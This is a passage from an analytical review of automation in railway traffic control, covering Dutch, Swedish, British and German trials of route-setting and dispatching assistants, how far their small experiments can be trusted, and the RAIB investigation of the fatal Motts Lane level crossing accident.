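In the session with late trains, average workload on a seven-point scale rose from 2.8 to 3.6 for signallers and from 2.2 to 3.3 for dispatchers. In the other session, it rose from 3.6 to 4.0 for signallers and from 3.5 to 4.0 for dispatchers, but these increases were small enough to be due to chance. Average trust in automation among all participants, including drivers, fell slightly during the day, from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5.

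Dressler and colleagues attribute the extra work mainly to a mismatch between the system and Dutch procedures. At present, when a passenger train is late, the signaller changes the time at which its route will be set. The planned times stay the same, and passengers see the original time plus the delay. An automatic train drives to the planned times, so when one ran late, the dispatcher had to change those times by replanning the train's path in the TMS.

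The traffic management system in the experiment did not detect or resolve conflicts, and the trackside equipment did not adjust train paths to avoid them. ProRail and Delft University of Technology had built a program that makes such adjustments, but these sessions did not use it. Signallers received more accurate arrival forecasts from the trains and saw some value in them. They also pointed out that existing plans contain errors, such as a planned speed of 100 km/h for a train restricted to 80 km/h. A driver can work around such an error, but the signallers wondered how automatic trains would deal with it.

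The fixed order of the sessions complicates the comparison but may not explain the higher workload with automatic trains. Participants said the afternoon sessions were easier because they already knew what would happen, which should have lowered that workload. However, faults in the simulation and unfamiliarity with the area could have raised it artificially. None of the dispatchers and only five of the 13 signallers already knew the area. Technical interruptions also prevented the researchers from measuring performance, so the experiment shows that the work felt harder but not whether trains ran later.

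Signallers and dispatchers judged the system unacceptable for operational use as it stood. Europe's Rail's *D39.2* (2026) summarises the same series of tests more positively, stating that they "validated the interaction" between traffic management, ETCS and automatic driving. Both accounts can be true if the equipment exchanged data correctly but the people had too much to do. Dressler and colleagues give the technology a readiness level of 5 out of 9, but estimate its readiness for the people who will use it at only about 3 on a similar scale.

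They think either suppliers could adapt the TMS to Dutch jobs and procedures, or ProRail could reorganise the jobs around the way European systems work.

### Swedish tools for faults and replanning

In Sweden, the rail infrastructure manager Trafikverket and the transport research institute VTI developed a support tool for dispatchers. Europe's Rail's *MOTIONAL D13.1* (2025) lists trespassing and infrastructure problems found by railway staff as the situations they were working on. The experiment dealt with infrastructure problems, in particular "order management", which probably means preparing and issuing instructions after a fault.

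Four dispatchers each worked through two simulated scenarios of two hours, one with the tool and one without. The scenarios had either a major or a minor disruption. According to FP1 MOTIONAL, the tool reduced workload in order management, dispatchers performed better with it, and its usability was very high. Dispatchers rated their workload on the same nine-point scale as in the London experiment. The researchers also recorded heart rates, but problems with the monitor produced unrealistic results, so the evidence on workload comes from the dispatchers' ratings.

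Four dispatchers each did two scenarios, for a total of eight runs. If these were split evenly between major and minor disruptions, with and without the tool, each combination had only two runs, so one unusually skilled dispatcher could change the result. The two-hour sessions are an advantage because they leave time for delays to spread and for a dispatcher to tire. The developers say only that the tool "seems to deliver" the effects they wanted, and they still have to connect it to other systems and revise the interface.

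Hitachi trained selected users for a day on a tool that suggests how to respond to alarms, then had them manage simulated disruptions the next day. FP1 MOTIONAL reports that they received the right information about events and what to do. But they had no session without the tool for comparison, so the test doesn't show whether it improved their work.

Swedish research on dispatchers' tools goes back to at least 2002, when Kvist, Hellström and colleagues surveyed how dispatchers handle conflicts in order to design simple tools for them. Hellström, Sandblad and colleagues followed in 2003 with *Experimental evaluation of decision support tools for train traffic control*. *Future Train Traffic Control*, an Uppsala University dissertation, describes a move from "control by exception", in which dispatchers step in when a problem arises, to "control by replanning", in which they keep the plan up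 to date in advance. Uppsala and Trafikverket designed prototype interfaces for this way of working.

The added workload in the Dutch experiment also came from replanning, but the dispatchers there had no conflict detection and were following procedures designed for something else. The Swedish researchers studied the dispatcher's work first and designed the interface to suit it. ProRail's option of reorganising jobs around the system would probably need similar work on the interface.

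### Why automation helped in some experiments and not in others

The most important difference is whose work the machine took over. ARS set routes that the signaller would otherwise have set by hand, so trackerball use fell from 389 to 108 seconds per 15 minutes. The Swedish tool helped with an existing dispatcher task. In the Netherlands, software took over the driver's task and created a new one in the control room, so there was little reason to expect a lower workload for signallers or dispatchers.

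ARS also had the advantage of being familiar to its users. The London signallers had worked with it for years and had found ways around its faults, including reminders. The Dutch signallers and dispatchers were working with automatic trains for the first time, after only a short training session. Their workload might fall with experience even if nothing else changed, but conflict detection would still be missing.

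Disruption reduced the advantage of ARS in London and the disadvantage of automatic trains in the Netherlands. The Dutch result may be because, once the points had failed, the dispatcher had to replan trains whether or not they were automatic. The two experiments used different workload scales, so the sizes of the changes are not comparable.

ProRail could test this explanation by repeating the late-train session with conflict detection turned on, and again with revised procedures. If conflict detection alone brought workload back down, the main problem was missing software, but if procedures also had to change, better software would not be enough.

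Lower workload is not always an improvement. *Workload Dynamics in Safety-Critical Monitoring Roles*, which uses operational data from Belgian traffic controllers, links errors to having too little to do as well as too much. In its model, the comfortable range between the two shrinks as people become tired. A workload rated 1.77, below "minimal effort", may be pleasant for 15 minutes but could be a problem late in a night shift. The London experiment was too short to show whether signallers would have become less attentive.

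### Wrong proposals and over-reliance

People over-rely on software when they accept its wrong output and under-rely on it when they reject its correct output. None of the three experiments deliberately gave staff a wrong proposal, so none measured either tendency directly.

The London experiment came closest, because ARS had no information about the closed platform and signallers had to stop it from sending trains there. But a researcher had told them about the closure, so they did not have to notice for themselves that ARS was about to make an error. Leaning back is not evidence of over-reliance either. Signallers leaned back less once the platform had closed, and Balfe and colleagues think leaning back helps them keep track of what the software is doing.

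They also cite earlier research suggesting that automation may be worse than none if it is right less than 70 per cent of the time. They could not measure how often ARS was right after the platform closed, because signallers kept forcing it to make the correct decisions. The timetable score therefore reflects the signallers and ARS together.

An overall score can even reward over-reliance. Suppose a rescheduler makes 20 proposals, one of which is bad. A dispatcher who accepts them all is right 19 times. A dispatcher who rejects the bad proposal and two good ones is right only 18 times and scores lower, even though accepting the bad proposal may cause more delay than rejecting the two good ones. Researchers need to count the two kinds of error separately and measure the consequences of each.

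Railway researchers have prepared for studies like this but have published few results. In *Dispatcher Reliability Analysis*, Belmonte, Boulanger and Schön (2009) connected a train supervision system to a traffic simulator to collect data on human reliability. They note that supervision systems can contribute to dangerous situations, even though other equipment performs the safety functions and engineers therefore do not treat supervision systems as safety-critical.

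The European project AI4REALNET, which covers electricity grids, railways and air traffic, has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, including ways to measure workload and trust. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a summary of the project's work up to September 2025, reports no results from railway staff.

Explanations are another possible remedy that still needs testing on dispatchers. Leyli-abadi and colleagues favour showing evidence for and against several options, partly to limit over-reliance and under-reliance. *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* (Ließner, Renold and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets dispatchers inspect the reasons for each local decision and adjust the program within fixed limits. The method prevented deadlock in all five of the paper's Flatland scenarios, but the researchers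 had not tested it with users.

A good explanation could help a dispatcher see that the software has missed a closed platform, but it could also make a bad proposal more convincing. To find out which happens more often, researchers could give dispatchers the same wrong proposals with and without explanations. They should include some proposals that a dispatcher can recognise as wrong from the screen, and others that are wrong only because of information given in a telephone call.

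Some of the Dutch drivers wanted their display to show what the automation was about to do, such as when it planned to start braking, because they remained responsible for the train and could be blamed for the automation's mistakes. Signallers also have difficulty telling what automatic route setting (ARS) is about to do.

### Taking over when automation fails

A signaller who takes over from failed software needs situation awareness, which means knowing where the trains are, where they are going and what the software was about to do. Balfe and colleagues did not measure it in their experiment because nobody had a validated way to do so in rail signalling.

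Experts often act on knowledge they cannot easily put into words, so questioning them can miss some of what they know. *Explicit or implicit situation awareness?* (2016), a Dutch study, therefore looked for implicit awareness, which is intuitive and partly unconscious, in train traffic controllers. A signaller might get a train's number wrong when asked and still set the right route for it in time.

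The closest rail evidence on human takeover is about driving trains. Naumann and Adam (2025) describe a tablet that staff can use, on board or remotely, to move a train after its automatic driving system fails. Users tried it on a model railway, a test track and public track. The results indicated lower situation awareness, and the researchers concluded that the interface and the technical conditions needed improvement.

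Taking over traffic control may be harder, because a signaller handles many trains at once and cannot stop them all without causing long delays. In the London experiment, ARS kept working after the platform closed, so the rise of nearly two points in workload reflects only a partial takeover. A fuller test would be to switch ARS off without warning, some minutes into a busy period, and measure how long the signaller took to set the next few routes correctly. Comparing signallers who had been leaning back with those who had been sitting up would show whether the way they watched affected that time.

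### What four to 26 people can show

These experiments gain some strength from comparing each person with themselves. If automation made no difference and each person's result was equally likely to go up or down, the chance that all n people would change in the same direction is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

The probability of complete agreement by chance is 12.5 per cent for four people, so even if all the Swedish dispatchers agreed, it could easily be luck. For six people it is about 3 per cent, below the 5 per cent limit that researchers usually accept. Six signallers can therefore be enough to establish a large and consistent effect, such as the difference in workload between ARS and manual signalling, but they are too few to establish a small one, such as the 3-point difference between ARS and fixed routes in the timetable score.

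The 26 Dutch operators worked in teams, so they provide less evidence than 26 people tested separately would. Members of a team share the same trains, and a slow dispatcher may leave the signallers with more to do. For anything that depends on teamwork, the effective sample size is closer to seven.

Small experiments are good at finding common problems. If a fault in an interface or procedure affects one user in three, the chance that at least one of four users will run into it is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or 80 per cent. With six users the chance is 91 per cent. The mismatch between automatic trains and Dutch procedures is one such problem, and ProRail can start fixing it without a larger sample.

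Participants must resemble the people who will use the system, and the simulator must resemble their work. The London signallers all came from one signal box, and the Dutch drivers were test drivers who had used automatic driving before. *Assessing gaming simulation validity for training traffic controllers* (van Lankveld, Sehic and colleagues, 2016) stresses that conclusions from ProRail's simulations depend on how valid those simulations are. In the 2026 experiment, signallers rated the simulation's realism 3.9 out of 5, and drivers rated it 3.1.

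A small experiment, however, can easily miss rare mistakes. If a proportion p of people would make a certain mistake, the chance that none of n participants makes it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none of them makes it, the highest value of p that would still give at least a 5 per cent chance of that result is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Participants, none of whom makes the mistake | Proportion of all staff who might still make it |
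|---|---|
| 4 | Up to 53% |
| 6 | Up to 39% |
| 26 | Up to 11% |

Giving each person several chances to make the mistake helps, but an experiment can still miss a rare one. Suppose dispatchers accept one in every thousand harmful proposals, and an experiment presents ten to each of 26 people. There is a 77 per cent chance that nobody accepts any of them. At the same acceptance rate, a control centre that received five harmful proposals a day would accept one about every 200 days.

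## Automation in working control centres

In British control centres, Automatic Route Setting (ARS) sets the next route unless the signaller intervenes. In Germany, recommendations from DB InfraGO's assistant, ADA-PMB, lapse if the dispatcher does nothing. Signallers who disagree with ARS therefore have to act, but German dispatchers can often reject a recommendation by ignoring it, which makes their disagreement harder to observe.

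### An afternoon's work with ARS

Balfe and colleagues watched 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres to find out how they use ARS on ordinary working days. They made 24 observations of 90 minutes, always between 4.30 and 6 pm, so that each workstation had nearly the same traffic every time. All the signallers were men with at least five years' experience of ARS, and three happened to be on duty for two observations.

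Every five seconds, an observer noted what the signaller was doing. The observer recorded "monitoring" only if the signaller was doing nothing else. "Quiet time" meant any activity unrelated to signalling, such as chatting, reading a newspaper or making tea.

| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Quiet time | 22% | 4% | 66% |
| Planning, such as looking up timetables | 11% | 3% | 23% |
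| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Communicating | 8% | Under 1% | 21% |

Most of the remaining time went on watching level crossings by camera, which signallers did at only one of the centres.

An intervention with the trackerball lasted 8 seconds on average. At that length, a signaller who spent 9 per cent of a 90-minute session intervening would have made about 60 interventions, or one every minute and a half. The signaller who intervened least would have made about seven, and the one who intervened most nearly 130. Not all of these were disagreements with automatic route setting (ARS), because it cannot do some tasks and one signaller had chosen not to use it at all. But the signallers were clearly doing more than supervising, even though 13 of the 24 sessions ran with no problems.

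While monitoring, signallers sat back slightly more than they sat up. They tended to sit up between interventions, watching for about 13 seconds at a time. Many interventions also followed sitting back, so signallers were still taking in information while they sat back. Nobody left the workstation for more than three minutes. The longest time anyone spent at the desk without signalling was 4 minutes 35 seconds, long enough for ARS, which checks for routes to set every ten seconds, to check 27 times.

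Balfe and colleagues attribute the differences on each workstation mainly to the individual signaller, since the traffic was almost the same. But one signaller, observed twice on the same workstation, intervened far more on one day than on the other, even though both days reportedly ran smoothly. This weakens the explanation, although another signaller's two sessions were very similar. Three observations per workstation are too few to separate a person's habits from the events of a particular session.

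The study also did not measure train delay. Its activity records would look the same whether a signaller who rarely intervened was letting automatic route setting (ARS) make poor decisions or avoiding unnecessary work.

### Understanding, trust and intervention

At the end of each session, the researchers asked the signaller how far he agreed with 19 statements about ARS. All the signallers agreed that it performed well in normal conditions, but they rated it poorly during disruption. Responses to "I trust ARS" were neutral overall, though three signallers strongly disagreed.

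Balfe and colleagues then compared signallers who had intervened more than others on the same workstation with those who had intervened less. After they excluded repeat visits and two disrupted sessions, the high-intervention group had five signallers and the low-intervention group had eight. The low-intervention group was more likely to agree with "I understand how ARS works", "I understand why ARS makes the decisions it does" and "I trust ARS". The groups also differed on four other statements, but not on any about competence.

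Most laboratory research has found that trust depends mainly on how reliable and competent the automation is. Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding and feedback may matter more in real safety-critical work. However, one would also expect their result if all of these factors matter. In a laboratory, researchers can give some people a reliable machine and others an unreliable one, but these signallers all used the same system. Its reliability varied little, so differences in reliability could hardly explain why colleagues on the same workstation behaved differently.

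The correlation does not show that understanding ARS causes people to trust it, because the researchers only compared each answer with how often people intervened. Trust could also lead to understanding. A signaller who lets ARS act instead of stepping in early sees how its decisions turn out and may learn how it works. A general liking for ARS could also lead someone to agree with both statements and to intervene less.

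The study also relied on signallers' own ratings of their understanding and did not test whether they could predict the next route ARS would set. A signaller who knows where ARS fails might intervene often and still report not understanding why it fails. Because the questionnaire came after the session, a frustrating session could have affected both the number of interventions and the answers.

Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The researchers compared 19 statements for each of three activities (monitoring, intervening and quiet time), making 57 comparisons. If there were no real differences, about three would still pass the usual 5 per cent significance test. Nine passed, which suggests that some of the differences are real, but none of the nine passed a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

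A better test would be to explain the rules of ARS to half the signallers, chosen at random, and observe both groups before and after the training. If the trained group became better at predicting ARS, trusted it more and intervened less, that would be good evidence that understanding was the cause. Recording delays would show whether intervening less was an improvement.

### How ADA-PMB produces a recommendation

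ADA-PMB is mainly for routine dispatching. Zieger and Richta describe how it works, and slides by Richta (2025), who heads DB InfraGO's algorithms team, add some details. The program goes through seven steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the area, including the track layout, closures, timetable, train positions and routes already set.
2. It works out each train's possible routes and speed profiles. A speed profile describes how the train accelerates and brakes through a section. Every train must be able to stop at each main signal and then get back up to full speed, which gives ten possible profiles between two signals in one simple example.
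3. It prepares hints for the optimiser. Heuristics estimate the shortest possible running times and identify parts of the previous solution that are still usable. For trains with no usable values, a trained model predicts a speed profile.
4. It searches for the plan with the least weighted delay at passenger and freight customers' stops, for at most 60 seconds. The target for S-Bahn (suburban) networks is under 30 seconds.
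5. It discards the plan unless the optimality gap is 10 per cent or less.
6. It compares the plan with the current situation, because trains have moved and signallers may have set routes since the snapshot. It then tries to keep to the planned times as closely as it still can.
7. It turns the result into recommendations to change the order of trains, their track or their line. Each one shows the trains, the place and the time left to act.

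The hints are useful because the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten profiles for each section, a train passing through five sections has up to 100,000 combinations, although many are impossible because the train must enter each section at the speed it left the last one. The trained model improves performance by up to about 10 per cent. The developers also tested a model that predicted whether two trains should swap places, but it brought no significant gain and they do not use it.

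Discarding weak results means that the dispatcher sometimes gets no recommendation. According to Zieger and Richta, a typical target is for at least 90 per cent of runs at peak times to reach a gap of 10 per cent or less. ADA-PMB issues recommendations every minute, so a system that only just met this target could have 12 failed runs in a two-hour peak. These failures would probably cluster when there were many conflicts, leaving the dispatcher without help for several minutes when it was most useful.

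The time limit also restricts how large an area the program can handle, so DB InfraGO divides the network and runs a separate copy for each part. Suppose the copy for area A plans for a fast train to overtake a slow one before both enter area B. Without this information, the copy for area B may make an oncoming train wait much longer than necessary. The copies therefore pass on the expected times of trains that are about to cross the boundary. Information travels only in the direction of the train, so the copy for area B cannot send back a request for a different order. The copies also finish at different times, and their plans may take several runs to settle. Dispatchers near a boundary may see recommendations change during those minutes.

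ADA-PMB does not check whether two journeys need the same crew or vehicle, partly because it lacks the data. A dispatcher may therefore have a good reason to reject a plan that the program has proved nearly optimal. For example, if the locomotive for a 10.15 departure is on a late freight train, holding that freight train may cause far more delay than the program calculates.

### Fairness between train companies

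Zieger and Richta explain that DB InfraGO chose optimisation over a trained model partly because it must not discriminate between train companies. An optimiser has a stated objective and measures how far its result is from the best possible one, and DB InfraGO can show both to a regulator.

This is a good reason to use optimisation, but a plan with a small gap can still be unfair if the priorities in the objective function are unfair. A 10 per cent gap also allows more than one plan to pass the check. Suppose two passing plans have the same total weighted delay, but one delays company X by five minutes and the other delays company Y by the same amount. If the solver always returned the plan that delayed X, the pattern would be unfair to X even though each recommendation was defensible. Hints could contribute to such a pattern because they influence which of several good plans the solver finds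 in a minute.

Regulators need to examine many recommendations together. According to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* (2025), Richta told a conference that the Federal Network Agency, the German regulator, checks rigorously to prevent bias towards Deutsche Bahn's own trains.

Human dispatching decisions are not necessarily easier to explain than automated ones. In March 2026, a German taskforce on rail reliability reported that train companies found some dispatching decisions opaque and mistrusted them. At the time, people made all such decisions except in pilot projects. The taskforce wants the companies affected to be told the dispatching assistant's rules and the resulting decisions (Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn, 2026).

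Deutsche Bahn does use reinforcement learning in another dispatching tool, KI Dispo. *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (Richta and Deutsch, 2024) compares it with ADA-PMB. KI Dispo is for dispatchers at a train company, who manage that company's own trains and try to keep its passengers punctual, so treating competitors equally is less of a concern. The tool can show the effects of a decision up to an hour ahead.

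The two tools may recommend different actions. A company might want to hold a train for connecting passengers when ADA-PMB recommends moving it out of the way of other trains. The taskforce describes a "negotiator" component that would take companies' proposals into account. This component could also bring in some of the missing information about crews and vehicles.

### From the recommendation to the signal

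Even a good recommendation takes time to carry out with the separate window and telephone calls used in the pilots. The average telephone call in the British observations lasted 28 seconds. If German calls are about as long, and reading and checking take another half-minute, each recommendation takes about a minute. When five conflicts appear together, the dispatcher reaches the last one after about four minutes. By then, the trains in that conflict may already have passed the place where one could overtake the other.

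This explains how a dispatcher under stress can leave recommendations unused even if they agree with them. Ignoring the window may also be sensible, because a dispatcher who knows the area can sometimes give an instruction by telephone faster than they can find the matching recommendation.

In the earlier example, once recommendations are part of the main control system, a warning symbol would appear at the station where trains 567 and 1234 conflict. The dispatcher would click on it to see the recommended overtaking move. If the dispatcher accepted the move, the signaller would receive the proposal and accept or reject it.

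When a signal fails in Germany, a train driver needs an order from the signaller before continuing, usually by telephone. According to the taskforce, DB InfraGO's tests showed that sending the order digitally generally halves the train's waiting time. The taskforce estimates that this change, which uses no AI, could improve long-distance punctuality by up to two percentage points.

But a call also gives the signaller a chance to mention something the dispatcher doesn't know. If they each approve the proposal with a click instead, each may assume that the other has checked it properly. Suppose each would miss one bad proposal in five when working alone. If they check independently, both miss one in 25. If the signaller relies on the dispatcher's approval and misses four in five of the bad proposals the dispatcher approved, both miss four in 25.

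Some lines have no separate dispatcher. On parts of the line from Munich to Lindau, the signaller receives the recommendation, decides whether to follow it, checks that the move is safe and sets the route. This removes the need for a call, but also the second person's judgement. Existing safety systems still block unsafe routes.

For major disruption, the taskforce proposes a simpler approach, in which DB InfraGO and the train companies would agree plans in advance for particular closures and put them into effect "at the push of a button". The plans would cover diversions, early turn-rounds, crews and vehicles. Munich's S-Bahn already uses some such plans. The German plans could go unused, as the contingency plans in ARS did, unless staff know about them and practise using them.

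### What the 70 per cent figure means

Richta's slides report how often trains around Frankfurt joined a line in the order that ADA-PMB recommended. Trains followed the recommended order 7,183 times, or about 70 per cent of the time, and did not follow it 3,048 times. Those that followed it did about 100 seconds better on average in "relative position", which appears to mean the change in their lateness.

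Richta and Deutsch gave the same two figures in March 2024, so the later slides probably repeat an early result and do not show how the assistant has performed on the lines DB InfraGO has added since.

The 70 per cent figure measures how often dispatchers' decisions matched the recommendation, not how often they accepted it. A dispatcher who chose the recommended order without looking at the window is still counted as following the recommendation. When only two trains are merging, random choices would match the recommendation half the time. DB InfraGO could measure the assistant's influence by computing recommendations without showing them and checking how often dispatchers chose the same order.

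The 100 seconds is also hard to interpret because dispatchers did not choose at random which recommendations to follow. Suppose three-quarters of cases are simple, and a train loses one minute whichever order the dispatcher chooses. The rest are difficult, perhaps because a train has a fault, and the train loses three minutes whatever the order. Dispatchers follow 80 per cent of recommendations in simple cases and 40 per cent in difficult ones, or 70 per cent overall. The average loss is then 77 seconds when they follow the recommendation and 120 seconds when they do not, so the recommendation appears to save 43 seconds although it has no effect.

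The real figure may have been adjusted for such differences, since Richta calls it a statistical estimate, but the slides do not include the method. They show that the effect varied widely by location. It was largest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station and on the north side of Hanau.

Letting one train go first often makes another wait, so a gain for the trains that merge in the recommended order may not reduce delay across the whole area. The most useful result would be the change in total delay. DB InfraGO could measure this by showing recommendations in some randomly chosen weeks, hiding them in others and comparing all trains. The taskforce states that the company has already demonstrated an improvement of "up to" 100 seconds, which makes the evidence sound firmer than it is and presents an average as a maximum.

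Dispatchers can rate each recommendation anonymously with a thumbs up or down. Richta and Deutsch describe this feedback as mainly positive but give no figures.

### Trust after a mistake

Even a good algorithm produces wrong recommendations if its data is wrong. Richta (2025) notes in *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* that much railway data is entered by hand, and that older systems sometimes use data fields differently from their documentation.

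Richta warns that people often expect too much of an AI system at first and then lose all trust in it after a single mistake. This does happen, but it isn't inevitable. British signallers had seen ARS make poor decisions for years, yet all but one of those observed still had it switched on. A likely reason is that ARS saves them the work of setting most routes. ADA-PMB's recommendations currently add a window to read and calls to make, so a dispatcher who stops trusting them loses little by ignoring them.

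Putting the recommendations on the main screen could therefore increase their use even if their quality stayed the same. Richta says connecting an AI system to existing software usually takes far more work than developing the algorithm, and cites a rule of thumb that IT and organisational change take 95 per cent of a project's resources. This is a practitioner's judgement, but ADA-PMB's history is consistent with it. The optimiser has produced recommendations since 2020, but they still appeared in a separate window in late 2025.

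Richta also wants training to cover how accurate a system is and when not to use it. Training on ADA-PMB would include the fact that it ignores crews and vehicles. Dispatchers would then know which recommendations to question, and would be less likely to see a missed crew problem as proof that the whole program was faulty.

### Pilots and postponements

The first pilot began in October 2020 on the Berlin S-Bahn, where all trains run at similar speeds. In November 2022, DB InfraGO extended the trials to mixed traffic between Frankfurt and Hanau, with about 500 trains a day. Later pilot lines included Stuttgart to Plochingen and Munich to Lindau.

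Richta's slides from September 2025 mark the Berlin pilot as ended, and Berlin was not among the four active regions that Railway Gazette International listed in November. The slides don't give a reason. The pilot may have failed or may have served its purpose as an easy first test.

Integration into the main screen depended on a new dispatching system, which went live at the end of June 2025. In November 2025, Richta expected the integration by December 2026 and a full digital workflow by the end of 2027. In its March 2026 report, the taskforce expected the integration in early 2027. It also called for at least 10 pilot lines in 2026 and a staged national roll-out from early 2027, starting with about 10 to 20 sections of line.

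### The RTTP Updater in Sweden

Trafikverket and the Swedish research institute RISE have tested the RTTP Updater, a program that makes much smaller changes. It adjusts the Real-Time Traffic Plan so that trains can pass each other on single track without unnecessary stops. It works with connected driver advisory systems, which recommend a speed to the driver. According to Trafikverket's *Operativt beslutsstöd i realtid pilot C-DAS*, these systems receive updates to the plan in near real time, while simpler ones calculate their advice from a fixed timetable.

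Sweden has tested connected systems since 2011, but trains without them caused difficulties. Suppose a connected train running at 120 km/h is 10 kilometres, or 5 minutes, from a passing place. An oncoming train without the system is late, and the single track will not be free for 7 minutes. If the plan shows this delay, the connected train's driver can slow to about 86 km/h and pass through without stopping; otherwise the train arrives too early and has to stop and start again.

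The Swedish RTTP Updater uses a trained model to predict when each train will arrive and an optimiser to adjust the plan. The traffic controller sees the proposed plan in the traffic management system. This division of work resembles ADA-PMB's, but the predictions matter more. A poor prediction of arrival time can produce the wrong plan, whereas a poor prediction of a speed profile in ADA-PMB mainly slows the search.

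In November 2025, Europe's Rail reported that early predictions were accurate to within 30 seconds and that traffic controllers had responded positively. At 86 km/h, a train covers about 700 metres in 30 seconds. An error of that size could still bring it to a red signal, so the plan needs some margin. The report does not specify how far ahead the model predicted or how many predictions were that accurate.

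FP1 MOTIONAL describes a later test in which a traffic controller used the program in real time for Öresundståg passenger trains, operated by VR, between Växjö and Hovmantorp in southern Sweden. The developers report that the predictions were better than the controller expected, that the proposed plans were easy to handle, and that traffic flow improved as expected when trains followed them. They also say the program relieves controllers of tiresome minor updates.

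Testing with real trains is an important step beyond the simulations described earlier, because drivers do not always follow advice and the controller has other work to do. But the developers have not published how many plans the controller accepted, how many stops the trains avoided or how much time they saved. Their conclusion about workload is not based on measurement either, though it would be fairly easy to check by counting the plan changes a controller makes by hand with and without the program.

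The developers believe the handling of proposed plans could be automated. This seems reasonable for changes of a minute or less that do not alter the order of trains, because approving each one could take more effort than it saves. A change in where two trains pass is different because it may put a train at another platform or use up a gap the controller had promised to track workers. The National Transport Library Research Database lists a further project to improve the program's handling of real-time data and its connection to the test environment for Trafikverket's digital planning system.

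### Claims without operating results

Suppliers sometimes draw conclusions about daily operation from tests that did not measure it. In their poster on AMP, the optimiser demonstrated on Norway's Narvik line, Siemens and Hacon conclude that AMP delivers "highly robust traffic management under real operational conditions". The only results in the poster are a computing time and a worked example with one late train and one restricted platform. Indra concludes in its poster that its automatic conflict resolution effectively reduces dispatchers' workload. The number of forecast conflicts fell in its virtual laboratory test, but the poster reports no measurement of workload.

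Fewer conflicts probably mean less work for dispatchers if they trust the automatic changes. If they check every change, some of their work shifts from resolving conflicts to checking.

The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the US freight railways' trade association, says that software suggests routes and sequences and can model possible problems before they arise. In a 2026 briefing, AAR credits these tools with keeping trains moving efficiently but stresses that the dispatcher's judgement remains decisive. The briefing gives no figures for delays or for how often dispatchers follow the suggestions. An American freight railway could be a particularly useful place to test these tools, because its long trains make deadlock a more pressing problem than in Europe. The railway could report how often dispatchers accepted suggestions, how often the software warned of a deadlock, how often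 the dispatcher changed the plan in response, and how often trains got stuck anyway.

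## Accidents and incidents involving automated traffic control

The interlocking keeps trains apart, but it gives less protection to people who cross the railway or work on it. They depend on warning lights, speed limits and what signallers tell them. Investigators in Britain and Japan have examined several cases, one involving a death, in which route-setting software, a faulty display or lost data may have put such people in danger.

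### The red light at Motts Lane

On the evening of 24 January 2013, a train travelling at almost 100 mph struck and killed a cyclist at Motts Lane level crossing, near Witham in Essex. He had used the crossing regularly for about six years. A red light was showing and an alarm was sounding when he rode onto the track. According to RAIB's *Fatal accident at Motts Lane level crossing, Witham, Essex* (2014), users habitually ignored both.

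Users of the Motts Lane crossing opened the gates themselves and relied on small red and green lights to know when to cross. A legal order required the red light to come on at least 40 seconds before the fastest train could arrive. Someone on foot needs about 8 seconds to cross, and Network Rail's standard allows 11.5 seconds for people with bicycles or pushchairs. The warning was much longer because the crossing was legally on a bridleway and horse riders need time to open gates, but RAIB found no evidence that anyone had crossed with a horse.

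A fast train from London triggers the warning 1.9 kilometres from the crossing and arrives about 42 seconds later. Some trains stop at Witham station, 700 metres before the crossing. If they triggered the warning at the same point, the light would stay red while they slowed down, stood at the platform and pulled away.

The designers therefore gave signallers two settings. With the "non-stopping" setting, the train triggers the warning at the distant point. With the "stopping" setting, the interlocking holds the signal at the end of the platform at red. The crossing light turns red 75 seconds after the train reaches the platform, and the signal clears 10 seconds later. A train that leaves as soon as the signal clears reaches the crossing about 44 seconds after the light turns red.

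Some signallers used the non-stopping setting for every train from London. Signals around Witham are unusually close together, so a red signal at the end of the platform also slows a train's approach to the station, and drivers running late had asked for a clear run. Like the signallers Balfe interviewed, these signallers also wanted to avoid sending a train towards a red signal that the driver might miss. RAIB found no evidence that anyone had trained them to use the stopping setting or told them how it affected the crossing. The crossing had no telephone, so no user had ever rung to ask why the light stayed red.

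Automatic route setting (ARS) lengthened the closure even when signallers chose the right setting. The engineers who programmed it wanted to avoid closing the crossing too early, so they made ARS wait until a stopping train had reached the platform before setting its onward route. But the interlocking applies its 75-second delay only if that route is already set when the train arrives. ARS set the route too late, so the light turned red almost as soon as the train reached the platform. The designer apparently did not know the interlocking already had a delay. Setting the route one track section earlier would have restored the intended closure time.

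| Train and method | Time the light is red before the train arrives |
|---|---|
| Train that does not stop at Witham | About 40 seconds |
| Stopping train, signaller uses "stopping" and sets the route early | About 44 seconds |
| Stopping train, "stopping" setting, ARS sets the route | Over 1.5 minutes |
| Stopping train, signaller uses "non-stopping" | Over 3.5 minutes, often more than 5 |

Each part of the system did its job, but nobody was responsible for how long people had to wait at the crossing. The interlocking kept trains apart, and the lights always gave at least the required warning. ARS set routes from the timetable, and signallers kept trains moving and away from red signals. The Network Rail staff who visited the crossing believed that the lights were working as designed, and RAIB found no evidence that any of them had timed the warning.

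Later changes made the problem worse. Network Rail said in a 2016 lesson for its engineers that it had changed the timetable and the length of station stops without giving enough thought to the crossing. A rescheduler that held a train at the platform after the light had turned red would also lengthen the wait.

### How far the long closures explain the death

The train that hit the cyclist was not due to stop at Witham. The signalling recorder shows that the warning began 45 seconds before the train arrived, so neither the signallers' use of the wrong setting nor the ARS timing error lengthened the warning that evening. If they contributed to his death, it was because he had learned from long warnings on other days that a red light could last for minutes.

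RAIB concludes that long closures were "probably a factor" in the general misuse of the crossing, but only possibly led this cyclist to disregard the light. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) defines "probable" as meaning that a factor very likely applied, and "possible" as meaning that there is some evidence for it but much more doubt.

RAIB is more certain of two other causes. The cyclist disregarded the light and the alarm, and Network Rail had not replaced the crossing with a bridge, although it had considered one since 2003. In August 2012, a planning inspector refused to let the crossing close, mainly because the application did not commit Network Rail to building the bridge. The cyclist may also not have seen the train, or may have thought it was standing at the station. At the gate after dark, RAIB's investigators could not clearly tell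 that a train was moving towards them until it was less than five seconds away.

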